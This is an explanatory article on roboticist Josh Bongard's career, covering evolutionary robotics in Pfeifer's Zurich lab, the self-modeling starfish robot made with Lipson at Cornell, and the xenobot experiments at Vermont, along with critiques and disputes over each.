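# Josh Bongard: his career in robotics, from Zurich to Vermont, and his views on safe AI

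## How did Bongard come to robotics, and what did he work on in Zurich?

Josh Bongard is a Canadian roboticist and a professor at the University of Vermont. He is best known for a robot that worked out the shape of its own body and for xenobots, small moving organisms that he and his colleagues built from frog cells using a computer-generated design. People interested in AI safety cite him for his claim that safe AI needs a body.

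Bongard earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at McMaster University in Canada in 1997, then a master's degree at the University of Sussex in England. From 1999 to 2003 he worked on a doctorate at the University of Zurich under Rolf Pfeifer, who directed the university's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He told Vermont Life (2014) that as a child he played video games, built things and loved animals, and wondered why real machines were so clunky compared with the metal cats and humans in Hollywood films. A book he read as an undergraduate gave him the idea of borrowing from nature to build better machines. He went to Europe because no graduate program in North America then combined his interests in robotics and biology, he says in *Joshua Bongard*, an interview for the University of Vermont's Honors College.

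### Bodies, controllers and artificial evolution

A robot has a morphology (the shape, structure and materials of its body) and a controller, the program or neural network that turns its sensor readings into movements. Most roboticists start from a finished body and improve the controller. Bongard took up an alternative called evolutionary robotics, which he describes in a survey of the field (Bongard, 2013). In this approach, an evolutionary algorithm designs the controller, the body or both. The algorithm generates a population of candidate robots in a physics simulation and scores each on a task. It deletes the low scorers, copies the others with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations, after which an engineer may build the best robot.

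Nobody can guarantee that such a search will find the best design or predict how long it will take. It also needs so many trials that most of the work happens in simulation. But the engineer has to settle far fewer details in advance. The results can be odd. Bongard told Vermont Life about a four-legged robot that his group expected to walk like a horse or a dog, but that ended up moving "like a break dancer doing the worm".

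The method goes together with embodiment, the idea that a body acting in the world shapes intelligence and may be necessary for it. Bongard recounts one of the field's earliest experiments, in which researchers evolved controllers for a robot with a camera that had to approach certain shapes and avoid others. The controllers often used only two small patches of pixels, which were enough because of the way the robot moved. A human programmer would more likely have written software to analyze the whole image.

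While Bongard was in Zurich, he and Paul evolved a simulated two-legged walker (*Making Evolution an Offer It Can't Refuse*, 2001). The walker had a waist, upper and lower legs, and motors at the hips and knees. Touch sensors in the feet and angle sensors in the joints fed a small neural network, whose outputs set the joint angles. Sixty numbers, the strengths of the network's connections, completely described each controller.

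Bongard and Paul began with 300 random lists of sixty numbers. Each list controlled the walker for up to 2,000 time steps and was scored by how far the walker went in the right direction. The simulator stopped a trial early if both feet left the ground, if the waist sank below the knees, or if the body twisted more than 90 degrees off course. In each of 300 generations, Bongard and Paul kept the best 150 lists and replaced the rest with mutated and recombined copies.

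In a parallel set of runs, Bongard and Paul added three numbers to the list, for the thickness of the lower legs, the upper legs and the waist. Over thirty runs of each kind, the runs with adjustable bodies did better on average, even though a longer list means a larger space to search. The winning bodies differed from one another and stayed fairly close to the fixed design, so the search had not simply found a better body. Bongard and Paul proposed an explanation that treats the score as height in a landscape. A controller on top of a low hill cannot improve by small steps, because every small step leads down. An extra dimension, such as leg thickness, may open a ridge that runs around the valley to a higher hill. They called such a ridge an "extradimensional bypass", a term they took from earlier work on evolution.

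They rightly called the evidence for this preliminary. They traced one jump in detail, in which a walker that scored 15.03 gave way to a descendant with seven changes to its controller and thicker lower legs, which scored 23.17. With the leg change undone, the descendant still scored 20.87. The thicker legs therefore contributed 2.30 points of the 8.14-point gain, but the controller changes alone were enough to outscore the original walker, so there was no valley to bypass in this case. Not every bodily parameter helped, either. When Bongard and Paul attached blocks of mass to the walker and let the search adjust the blocks' size and position, which added eight numbers to the search, two runs in twenty found a stable walk, the same number as with the blocks fixed.

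### Pfeifer's laboratory

This was one small instance of a general view in Pfeifer's group, that a suitable body can take over work engineers usually assign to the controller. Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard set out the view as thirteen design principles in *New Robotics* (2005). They cared about the interplay between an agent's physical makeup and the information processing it needs, though they granted that anyone who uses a robot studies embodiment in a trivial sense. Their method, "understanding by building", was to make a robot or simulation that, say, walks like an insect, and draw general principles from whatever made it work.

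The principle of cheap design is that engineers should exploit physics and the robot's surroundings. The standard example is the passive dynamic walker, a two-legged machine with no motors or computer that walks down a gentle slope. Gravity swings its legs like pendulums, while wide feet, soft heels and swinging arms keep it from toppling. It uses very little energy, but it stops working if the angle of the slope changes. Pfeifer and colleagues contrasted it with Honda's humanoid robot, which could climb stairs and push a cart but needed extremely complex control and wasted energy because its designers did not use the body's natural swing.

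Ecological balance is the principle closest to Bongard's own work. It means that an agent's sensors, motors and controller should match one another and the task in complexity, and that the designer should divide the work sensibly among morphology, materials and control. Fumiya Iida's four-legged robot Puppy is an example. Its controller only swung the hip and shoulder motors back and forth, and it had no sensors to detect the ground or the robot's tilt. Springs in the legs, a flexible spine and gravity turned the swinging into a stable run, with all four feet sometimes off the ground at once. Changing only the delay between the front and hind legs varied the speed between 20 and 50 centimeters per second. However, Puppy needed fairly slippery contact with the floor.

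A third principle, sensory-motor coordination, is that by moving, an agent produces sensor data that are easier to interpret. The camera robot with its two patches of pixels is an example.

The laboratory drew broad conclusions from such machines. Pfeifer and Gomez (2005), in *Interacting with the real world*, wrote that the previous two decades had "clearly shown" that true intelligence always requires interaction with a real physical and social environment. Puppy and the passive walker show only that springs and pendulums can replace computation in walking and running, which leaves open whether reasoning or language depends on a body in a similar way. *New Robotics* acknowledges that the prospect of evolving higher levels of intelligence is speculative.

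### Growing a robot from a genome

Pfeifer and colleagues also held that artificial evolution combined with growth was a necessary tool for designing embodied agents. Bongard had spent much of his doctorate building such a tool. In the experiment with Paul, people had designed the walker and the search could only thicken its parts. When a whole body is evolved, a genome that lists every part has to lengthen as the body becomes more complex. Bongard explains that growth rules avoid this because a rule that replaces one part with two can apply repeatedly, so a small genome can specify a large robot.

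Bongard's system was called artificial ontogeny, after the biological term for an individual's development. Bongard and Pfeifer describe it in full in *Evolving Complete Agents using Artificial Ontogeny* (2003). Development starts with a single sphere containing the genome, initially a string of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. A program scans the string and treats any number below about 0.10 as the start of a gene, so a random genome has around ten genes. The next seven numbers determine which of 24 simulated chemicals switches the gene on or off and at what concentrations, as well as which chemical the gene releases, how much of it, and where in the sphere.

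Two of the chemicals control size. When the growth promoter outweighs the growth inhibitor, the sphere grows, and when its radius has doubled, it splits into two spheres joined by a rigid rod and a hinge. Another seventeen chemicals change the neural network by duplicating, moving, deleting or converting neurons and by adjusting the connections between them. The last five only regulate other genes. Every new sphere has a touch sensor wired to a motor neuron, so the controller grows along with the body. A small dose of one chemical on one side of the first sphere gives the embryo an axis, much as a chemical gradient does in a fruit fly's egg.

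Growth stops after 300 time steps. The creature then has 1,000 steps to travel toward a target object while the simulator applies weak random forces to it. Its score is the average of ten such trials, which keeps a design from scoring well by luck.

Bongard and Pfeifer ran this search ten times, with 200 genomes over 200 generations. The best creatures tended to have a long body pointing at the target and a few outgrowths at the rear for balance, and they moved by rippling. In most runs, changes to the body were enough to produce a creature that traveled well, and the simple sensor-to-motor wiring that each sphere started with barely changed.

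A harder task produced more varied bodies. The creatures had to push a block whose sides were 70 times the starting radius of a sphere, and they could grow to up to 50 spheres. The best creatures from two runs each used all 50, pushing with a front appendage while the rear oscillated. In the middle of each body, several spheres had lost their motor neurons but kept their sensors, which Bongard and Pfeifer took as a sign that parts had begun to specialize.

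Bongard and Pfeifer's main theoretical interest was the timing of mutations. They compared successive champions within a run and found when the newer one's growth began to differ from the older one's. If the growth diverged early, the difference between the finished bodies could be large or small, and so could the gain in performance. Later divergence made only modest differences. They predicted that artificial ontogeny would outperform systems that specify a body's parts directly with parameters, because a search that can always make both large and small changes should be less likely to get stuck. The prediction is reasonable, but they did not test the two kinds of system against each other.

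The method worked less well in a follow-up experiment. Bongard (2002), in *Evolving Modular Genetic Regulatory Networks*, ran sixty searches for creatures that could travel fast over a flat plane. He counted only the distance covered in the second half of each trial, so that creatures would not be rewarded for merely falling forward. Some runs still produced creatures that fell over just after the halfway point. Others produced creatures that twitched randomly, or small walkers with no more than six parts. Only two runs produced large creatures that walked with several working joints.

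Bongard then used a technique from genetics to look for what set those two apart. He took one of the large walkers, picked out the five genes that directly regulated the most neuron-building genes, and regrew the creature with all five switched off. The body came out much as before, but none of its joints moved. This showed that the genome's instructions for the nervous system had become largely separate from those for the body, so a mutation could alter one without wrecking the other. He repeated the test on the best creature from each of the sixty runs, and the two large walkers were among the most modular by this measure. Bongard concluded that early modularity helped them succeed. However, two successes are a small sample, and the most modular genome of all belonged to a creature that had many working joints but barely travelled.

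When body and controller evolve together, it is hard to tell which of them is responsible for a behavior. Bongard and Pfeifer addressed this problem in *A Method for Isolating Morphological Effects on Evolved Behaviour*, a paper for a 2002 conference on the simulation of adaptive behavior. According to Labhart and Miyashita's *Adaptation of a distributed controller depending on morphology* (2008), Bongard and Pfeifer kept the neural controller constant across bodies of different size, mass and shape.

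In a companion study, *Relating Neural Network Performance to Morphological Differences in Embodied Agents* (2002), Bongard and Pfeifer evolved controllers for nine simulated bodies, from a three-legged one to segmented creatures with ten points of contact with the ground. All had the same number of sensors and motors and the same network layout, and only the connection strengths evolved. Bongard and Pfeifer then replaced the output of one hidden neuron at a time with noise and measured how far each creature could still travel. The damage was about equal across neurons in some bodies and uneven in others, which suggests that the body had influenced how work was divided among the neurons. They described this as a first attempt, and it did not establish which features of a body matter, although they suspected the number of legs.

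### The book with Pfeifer

Bongard left Zurich for Cornell University in 2003 but continued to write with his former supervisor, Pfeifer. Their book *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, published at the end of 2006, presented the laboratory's ideas to a general audience. The University of Zurich also lists later Chinese and Japanese translations. The book's central claim is that the body both constrains thought and makes it possible, so the kinds of thoughts people can have depend on the shape and materials of their bodies. In the foreword, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks put the view more starkly, writing that the body comes first and that intelligence evolved with it, more to modulate the body's behavior than to control it centrally.

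Kitano's review in *Nature* contrasted the book's robots, which should cope if a road is a little wider or rougher than expected, with a chess computer, which would fail catastrophically on a board with nine rows and columns. *How the body shapes intelligence* (Bownds, 2007) reprinted extracts from the review. The contrast doesn't separate the effect of lacking a body from the effect of narrow tuning. A chess program is brittle because people tuned it to one set of rules, and it might be just as brittle with a body.

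Christina Behme reviewed Pfeifer and Bongard's *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* largely favorably in 2007, but said critics might object that it concentrates on problems all animals share and neglects what is peculiar to human intelligence. All animals have bodies, but only humans evolved a complex language, which lets them detach themselves in thought from their physical surroundings. Embodiment alone does not obviously explain this difference. Behme also acknowledged that Pfeifer and Bongard did not claim to have solved the mind-body problem and repeatedly said their theory needed further research to confirm it.

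## What did Bongard and Hod Lipson show at Cornell?

From 2003 to 2006, Bongard was a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University in the Computational Synthesis Laboratory, run by the mechanical engineer Hod Lipson. In 2000, Lipson and Jordan Pollack had evolved simple moving machines in simulation and 3D-printed them, and the printed machines moved much as the simulated ones had. Lipson, Bongard and colleagues (2006) explain in *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines* that this method works only for movement that a simulator can predict accurately. Simulators cannot accurately predict fast legged movement, because small errors in the simulated mass or friction quickly grow into large ones.

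### The reality gap

Roboticists call the mismatch between simulated and real behavior the reality gap. Evolution makes it worse by fitting a controller to the quirks of the simulator. In *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience*, Bongard and Lipson (2014) give the example of a neural network whose timing comes to depend on the length of the simulator's time step. The network then has to drive real motors that respond more slowly. In one of the Cornell tests, controllers evolved in an approximate simulator failed completely on the target robot, which moved at random and made no headway.

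The alternative is to evolve controllers on the physical machine, as Zykov, Bongard and Lipson (2004) did in *Evolving Dynamic Gaits on a Physical Robot*. Their robot had nine legs and twelve pistons driven by compressed air from a paintball canister. It tried out each candidate controller in a cage while a camera tracked a red ball on one foot. The search found workable gaits, but every candidate needed a physical trial, and thousands of trials would take too long and wear the machine out. Trial and error is even less practical for a damaged robot far from help. Bongard told Scientific American, in *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, that a planetary rover attempting hundreds of thousands of movements might damage itself further "or fall off a cliff".

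### Evolving the simulator too

Bongard and Lipson's solution was to evolve the simulator along with the controller. They first tried it in 2004 on simulated robots that had lost a leg, a motor or a sensor. In most cases four or five trials on the damaged robot were enough to reconstruct the damage and recover most of the robot's original ability.

The idea departed partly from the embodied AI Bongard had learned in Zurich. Rodney Brooks, Pfeifer and others had emphasized robots without internal models because they thought constant interaction with the world could replace a model. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, presented their method as a combination of internal models and interaction with the world. The robot has a model of itself, derived from data it collects by moving.

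In its best-known form the algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. An evolutionary algorithm generates 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated robot with its own arrangement of parts. Every candidate performs the same movement in simulation. The algorithm scores the candidates by how closely their tilt matches the real reading.
3. A second evolutionary algorithm searches for a new movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most.
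4. The robot performs that movement, and the process returns to step 2 with one more reading to fit. It stops after 16 movements.
5. A third evolutionary algorithm takes the best self-model and evolves a gait for it in simulation. The robot then performs the gait.

Step 3 keeps the number of movements small. Suppose two self-models are left (the numbers here are invented). Model A has a certain leg on the left side of the body, and model B has it on the right. So far the robot has only pushed down with its front leg. Both models predicted a backward tilt of 10 degrees, and the sensor read 10 degrees, so the data can't separate them. Pushing the front leg half as far wouldn't help, since both models predict 5 degrees. Pushing down with the disputed leg is a much better test, because model A predicts a tilt of 12 degrees to the right and model B predicts 12 degrees to the left, a difference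 of 24 degrees. When the robot tries this, the sensor reads 11 degrees to the right. Model A is off by 1 degree and model B by 23, so the next round consists mainly of variants of model A.

In a real run, though, a model can be right about one leg and wrong about the others. In *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema*, Bongard and colleagues described a forerunner that scored each model by its worst error on any movement so far, so several close fits couldn't make up for one bad miss.

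### The starfish robot

The robot looked like a four-armed starfish. Its body was 14 centimeters square, with a leg on each side. Each leg had an upper and a lower segment, and the robot had eight motorized joints in all. In the earlier experiment, it kept its knees straight and made only random movements. Bongard and colleagues ran the search ten times with nine movements each, and one run found the full body plan.

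Bongard, Zykov and Lipson published the main experiment in *Science* in November 2006. They compared three ways of choosing the robot's 16 movements, running each thirty times with about the same amount of computing. In the first, the robot made all its movements at random before the modeling began. In the second, random movements alternated with rounds of modeling. The third was the full algorithm, which used disagreement among the models to choose the next movement.

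| Choice of movements | Runs with the correct body plan | Mean model error before damage | Mean error in damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, modeling afterward | 7 of 30 | 9.62 cm | 5.60 cm |
| Random, alternating with modeling | 8 of 30 | 9.70 cm | 4.55 cm |
| By disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.31 cm | 2.17 cm |

The success rates alone are weak evidence, since a difference between 13 and 8 successes in thirty runs could easily be chance. The errors are more convincing because they were smaller with the full algorithm, both before and after the damage, by more than the spread between runs would explain.

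Even the full algorithm got the body plan wrong in 17 of 30 runs, and a robot that doesn't know its own shape can't directly tell which runs went well. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson found that runs whose candidate models agreed more closely at the end tended to have more accurate models, though the correlation was moderate (0.425). They therefore picked the run with the most agreement and used its best model for everything that followed.

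They used this one model to evolve thirty gaits and tried each on the real robot, along with thirty random sequences of movements as a control. The evolved gaits consistently moved the robot forward, while the random sequences did not. The distances differed somewhat from the model's predictions. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson attributed the differences mainly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way. According to Scientific American, the robot moved by throwing its body forward, rather like an inchworm.

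Then they removed the lower part of one leg. The robot had no sensor that could detect the loss directly, so the algorithm had to infer it from how the body now tilted. Starting from the best earlier model, the algorithm found that the leg had become shorter and produced a new gait, with which the robot hobbled forward. Bongard and Lipson later used this experiment to distinguish resilience from robustness. A robust machine keeps the same behavior despite noise or change, whereas a resilient one drops a behavior that no longer works and generates a different one.

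The robot recovered slowly. It waited 20 minutes between movements, so a full set of 16 took about five hours, although Bongard expected that computers working in parallel could make this much faster. The roboticist Dario Floreano nonetheless told Weiss of *Science News* that the work was "a major advance in autonomous robotics".

### What the algorithm had in advance

The robot's algorithm started with a physics simulator, the number of limb segments, and the assumption that the parts began in a flat layout. It had to find how the eight segments connected and how long they were. Bongard put the number of possible arrangements at about 100,000. After the damage, the algorithm kept the arrangement it had already inferred and adjusted only the sizes of the limbs, so it could detect a shortened leg but not a leg that had moved to another place.

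The most detailed criticism came from Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), who presented a rival method in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*. They argued that the Cornell algorithm could devote much of its effort to parts of the body that don't matter for the task, and that it had no safeguard against the reality gap, so a gait evolved on a good self-model could still fail on the real robot. They also wrote that an external camera had measured the robot's tilt, but the *Science* paper lists two tilt sensors as part of the robot.

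Koos and colleagues left the self-model as it was before the damage. Their six-legged robot occasionally tried a gait and measured how far the result differed from the model's prediction. A second program learned from these trials which kinds of gait no longer worked as expected, and the search avoided them. The robot never identified which leg was broken. With 25 trials and 20 minutes, it recovered substantially better than with the other methods they tested, including Bongard's.

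This is a strong argument against full self-diagnosis when the only aim is to get the robot walking again quickly. But the shortcut depends on the damaged robot still resembling the old model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two families of methods, and says self-modeling can handle much larger changes.

### The dispute over priority

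Bongard told The Engineer that the starfish was "the first robot that can build up a description of its own body". The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in a letter to *Science*, *Prototype resilient, self-modeling robots* (2007). He credited the idea to Alexander Gloye and colleagues at the Free University of Berlin, whose soccer-playing robots had won their league at the 2004 RoboCup. *Learning to Drive and Simulate Autonomous Mobile Robots*, by Gloye, Göktekin and colleagues, shows that the Berlin group was already using learned models of how a robot drives.

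Schmidhuber's web page *Resilient, Self-Modeling Robots* quotes the group's 2005 account of disconnecting one of a robot's four motors. A camera system tracked the robot for a while as it drove, and a neural network learned how the damaged robot now responded to commands. A central computer then adjusted the commands accordingly. The robot drove accurately again, though somewhat more slowly than before.

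Schmidhuber has a good case that a robot had already recovered from unexpected damage with the help of a learned model of itself. But the Berlin network predicted how the robot would move in response to a command and contained no description of the robot's parts. The Berlin experiment therefore doesn't undercut Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's narrower claim to have built the first physical machine that recovered its own topology, meaning which part connects to which, with little prior knowledge.

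### From bodies to equations

The algorithm can also model systems other than robots. In a 2007 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bongard and Lipson used the same approach to infer equations from data. The candidate models were now sets of differential equations, and each test started the system from new initial values. The algorithm evolved equations that fit the measurements so far, then chose the starting values for which their predictions differed most. The review *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology* places this work among efforts at "machine science", which aim to automate the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back.

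### Self-modeling robots since then

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his Creative Machines Lab has largely replaced the evolved simulations with neural networks. In 2019 the lab presented an arm with four joints that learned a self-model without being given any physics. Lipson told Quanta Magazine, in *Curious About Consciousness?* (2019), that the starfish had needed the laws of motion only because the computers of the time were too weak. The arm made 1,000 random movements over about 30 hours, and a network learned to predict where its tip would land. After the researchers fitted a deformed part, the tip landed about 16 centimeters from where it should have been instead of within 4, which revealed the damage. Correcting the model took a tenth of the original practice time. However, the model predicted only the position of the tip, which is much less information than a body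 plan.

Later models covered the whole body. In 2022 the lab's robot learned in about three hours to predict the space it took up, according to Columbia Engineering. The Creative Machines Lab gives the accuracy as about one percent of the workspace. That setup needed five carefully calibrated depth cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used a single ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They collected 12,000 images with two different four-jointed arms. When they replaced part of one arm with a bent copy, the mismatch between predicted and real images revealed the change, and further training on new images corrected the model.

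Some robots now model themselves without an outside camera. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a twelve-jointed legged robot that learned to predict its own motion from one first-person camera. The method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) is closer to the starfish robot's. It compares readings from an onboard motion sensor with simulations of likely damage to identify which limbs are missing. It uses only the robot's normal gait, because random test movements might cause more damage. *BendGS* (2026) applies self-modeling to soft robots that bend along their whole length.

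Engineers still often supply the information that the starfish had to discover. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, built precise self-models of two arms and a four-legged robot, but told the program in advance which joint connects to which. They also showed that a good fit can be misleading. Two models of the same simulated arm produced images of similar quality, but one misplaced the arm's tip by 2.5 millimeters on average and the other by 34. Choosing movements on which the models disagree helps only if the robot's sensors can detect the difference between them.

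Lipson's group has most recently studied whether a robot needs a separate self-model at all. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained simulated robots to walk, turn in place and hop in a repeating cycle. Part of each robot's neural network stayed much the same as the task changed, far more so than in robots that practiced only one task. Freezing this part while the robot learned something new preserved performance better than freezing an equally large part of the rest, and damaging it did more harm. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call this part a minimal "self", without claiming that the robots are conscious, and interpret it as knowledge of the body, which all the tasks have in common. But the robots' bodies never changed during training, so the stable part could equally hold movement skills that the tasks share. Removing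 half a leg, as Bongard did in 2006, would be one way to test this.

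## What has Bongard built at Vermont, and with whom?

Bongard joined the University of Vermont's computer science department in 2006, the year the starfish robot appeared in *Science*. He is now Veinott Professor of Computer Science, according to the Foresight Institute's *Josh Bongard*. He runs the Morphology, Evolution & Cognition Laboratory, which studies how bodies and evolution contribute to cognition. The University of Vermont also lists him on the core team of its complex systems center. He created a public robotics course on Reddit called Ludobots and an outreach program called Twitch Plays Robotics.

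At Vermont, Bongard has published on subjects as varied as crowdsourced searches for predictors of obesity and household energy use, a neural network that predicts the outcome of head injuries, and estimates of the water stored in snow. He also worked with the roboticist Rebecca Kramer-Bottiglio on soft robots that change shape to suit their surroundings.

### Honors

In 2007 MIT's magazine *Technology Review* named Bongard one of its 35 leading innovators under 35. The same year, Microsoft Research gave him one of the five New Faculty Fellowships it awarded nationwide, for work on self-healing robots.

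His next major honor was the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, the US government's highest award for researchers starting independent careers. The National Science Foundation's *Joshua C. Bongard* cites his "innovative research in evolutionary robotics" and his involvement of students through robotics experiments. Sources date the award to either 2010 or 2011 because Bongard belonged to the 2010 class but the winners weren't announced until the following year. President Obama announced them on September 26, 2011, and greeted them on October 14, according to a photo caption in The White House's *President Obama Meets the Nation's Cutting-Edge Researchers* (2011). The University of Vermont's profile, *Josh Bongard*, mistakenly puts the ceremony in 2010.

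The award came with $500,000 in research funds over several years, according to the University of Vermont's *President Obama Honors UVM Robotics Scientist*. This money was probably Bongard's CAREER grant, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) gives to promising junior faculty who combine research and teaching, rather than an additional sum. NSF chooses its nominees for the presidential award from new CAREER grantees, according to its *PECASE* page. A copy of NSF award 0953837 on Grantome shows that Bongard's project received $407,503 for May 2010 to April 2015. The grant's abstract and the university's announcement describe the same research in nearly the same words, and both mention planned online tools that let outsiders run evolutionary experiments. The copy doesn't label the grant as CAREER, so the match is an inference. The university may have rounded the amount up to $500,000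 or quoted a typical figure.

Bongard shared the 2020 Cozzarelli Prize in Engineering and Applied Sciences with the three colleagues who made the first xenobots with him. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gives the prize each year to six teams for outstanding papers in the journal.

### The xenobot team

Sam Kriegman was Bongard's doctoral student and did the computational work on the first xenobots. He finished his doctorate at Vermont in 2020, did postdoctoral research at Tufts University and Harvard's Wyss Institute, and moved to Northwestern University in 2022. He is an assistant professor there and won a CAREER award of his own, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Sam Kriegman Receives Prestigious NSF CAREER Award* (2025).

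Michael Levin is a biologist who studies how groups of cells cooperate to build and repair bodies. He helped design the experiments and has supplied much of the biological theory around them. He works at Tufts and the Wyss Institute, according to *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026).

Douglas Blackiston, a developmental biologist, turned the computer's designs into living tissue. In *Biological Robots* (2023), written with Kriegman and colleagues, he describes himself as the scientist who "envisioned and constructed" all the living designs up to that point. He was also at Tufts and the Wyss Institute then.

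### From simulation to frog cells

Bongard had evolved bodies in simulation since Zurich, and the first xenobots extended that method to living tissue. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) began with simulated bodies made of small blocks. Passive blocks stood for frog skin and contracting blocks for heart muscle. An evolutionary algorithm scored each body by how far it moved in ten seconds while its muscle blocks contracted twice a second. The team ran the algorithm 100 times from different random starting populations and kept the best design from each run.

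Their first attempt produced designs that real tissue could not reproduce. The simulated bodies moved on dry land with finely tuned muscle timing, so they evolved powerful bounding gaits. The team then simulated water, with buoyancy and drag, and gave the muscle blocks random timing. The new designs touched the floor 93.3 percent of the time, up from 52.7 percent. Because the timing was random, the body's shape had to turn uncoordinated contractions into steady travel. Pfeifer's group had recommended dividing the work between body and controller in this way.

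The designs then went through two filters. The first scrambled the timing of the muscle blocks again and ranked the designs by how well they still moved, since a design that tolerates noise in simulation is more likely to work in reality. The second removed designs that Blackiston couldn't build. Living tissue closes small gaps, so any notch had to be at least 100 micrometers wide, about 12 percent of the body's length. The filter also rejected bodies that were more than half muscle, because muscle uses a lot of energy and leaves little room for other kinds of cells.

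To build the chosen design, Blackiston placed tissue that would become heart muscle between two pieces of embryonic tissue that would become skin. The layers healed together within an hour. He then carved them into shape with fine forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometers thick. Frog skin normally grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that can propel it through water. The team stopped the cilia from growing so that only the heart muscle could move the body.

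The team made six living copies of one design and compared them with 25 simulated runs. In 27 ten-minute trials, the copies tended to travel in the predicted direction, more consistently than chance would explain. The team then ran 22 more trials with the copies turned upside down. The inverted copies covered much less distance, as the simulation had also predicted. This is a good control because only the tissue's orientation had changed. However, the team tested just one of its evolved designs this way, and direction of travel is a modest thing to predict.

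The finished xenobots lived for days or weeks on the energy stored in their cells and could close cuts in their own tissue. Groups of them pushed loose particles into piles. Other abilities appeared only in the simulator. Some evolved bodies had a hole through the middle, which the algorithm later adapted into a pouch for carrying objects. Blackiston built a body with such a hole, but without the muscle to move it.

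### The replication experiment

The piles of particles suggested that xenobots might also gather loose frog cells, which tend to stick together and develop. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, using simpler xenobots that had no muscle. Each was a ball of about 3,000 skin cells that swam with its cilia.

They put twelve of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells and left them for 20 hours. The swimming balls pushed some of the cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls over five days. The researchers moved these offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells and started again. No offspring formed in dishes without parents, so currents and the stickiness of the cells could not explain the result.

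Four of the five trials produced one generation of offspring, and the fifth produced two. The offspring were fewer and smaller in each generation, and the process stopped when they were too small to swim.

The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a shape that would make a better parent. The algorithm simulated swarms of nine identical bodies and scored each shape by the number of generations it produced. Many of the 49 runs ended with a shape something like the letter C. Kriegman compared one such design to Pac-Man. In the Wyss Institute's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, he said that no human engineer would have come up with it and asked, "Why one tiny mouth? Why not five?"

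The mouth catches loose cells and carries them along, which makes larger piles. Blackiston built the C-shaped parents, and three trials with them produced two, three and four generations. A fungal infection cut short the two-generation trial. The average was 3 generations, up from 1.2 with round parents. Extra building material doesn't explain the increase, since the C-shaped parents had 61 to 91 loose cells per square millimeter and the round parents had up to 150. Tripling the density for round parents also barely enlarged their offspring.

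The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only eight trials. A more basic limit is that the C-shaped parents had round offspring, so the computer's design improved only the first generation, by helping it produce larger offspring. Across the eight trials, the size of the first offspring correlated strongly with the number of generations that followed (0.93).

Kriegman and colleagues also simulated a swarm that pushed wires, batteries and lights together while it replicated. The number of working lights grew with the square of time, and the researchers suggested that such machines could become more useful as they spread. That would require someone to supply ever more loose cells and electronic parts.

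### Are they robots, and do they replicate?

Developmental biologists objected to the vocabulary, largely on social media. They have long known that the animal cap, a piece of the early frog embryo, rounds up into a ball of skin, grows cilia and swims once it is removed. Many of them saw a xenobot as an animal cap with a new name. The four collaborators replied in *Biological Robots*, where each wrote a separate commentary, and they also disagreed with one another.

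Blackiston conceded that the simplest xenobots are animal caps and that biologists had known for decades that such tissue moves. He avoids the word "xenobot", doesn't regard the designs as organisms, and compares their cilia and muscles to windup toys. But he defended calling tissue a robot if someone has designed it to do a job. He argued that engineers already build robots from heart muscle on synthetic scaffolds, and that replacing the scaffold with skin shouldn't change what the thing is.

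Kriegman gave a similar definition, saying that parts of animals are not robots but become robots once people combine and shape them to produce a desired behavior. The muscle-driven bodies of 2020 and the C-shaped parents of 2021 meet that definition, but it is much harder to apply to the plain balls that replicated first. Kriegman added that xenobots have no known way to use their senses to guide their movement, and that so far "they cannot solve any problems at all".

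Levin argued that skin cells released from the rest of the embryo show abilities that nobody could have predicted from the frog's genome. Blackiston, who did the building, wrote that the data do not support press reports that the cells think or spontaneously invent new functions.

The term "self-replication" is also difficult to apply to xenobots. In the mathematician John von Neumann's theory, a self-replicating machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint. Kriegman and colleagues acknowledged that xenobots have no parts that clearly correspond to these. Bongard treated this as a reason to give up the old distinction between a machine and its instructions, or "tape". He argued that "the shape is the tape", because a xenobot's geometry determines how it moves and therefore whether it gathers cells.

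The experiment is evidence against that slogan. A tape passes instructions to the next generation, but the offspring did not inherit the C shape. The parents also did only a small part of the construction, pushing together living cells that could already become a swimming ball. People supplied the cells, changed the dishes and selected the largest offspring for each new round. Blackiston called it "a fragile process" that the investigator must adjust carefully. The term is defensible in the narrow sense that Kriegman and colleagues gave it, in which moving bodies assemble loose material into working copies, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that xenobots can multiply or evolve unaided.

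Eight months before the replication paper, Bongard and Levin had already given a more general answer to such objections in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021). They accept that organisms differ from the machines of the last century, but deny that this settles whether organisms are machines, because machines have changed. If a robot can learn, repair itself or take a form that no human planned, the lack of those abilities can no longer define a machine. They therefore want biologists and engineers to revise their definitions of words such as "machine", "robot" and "program" together. Levin later made the same complaint in Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, writing that many who reject the comparison never specify which kind of machine they mean.

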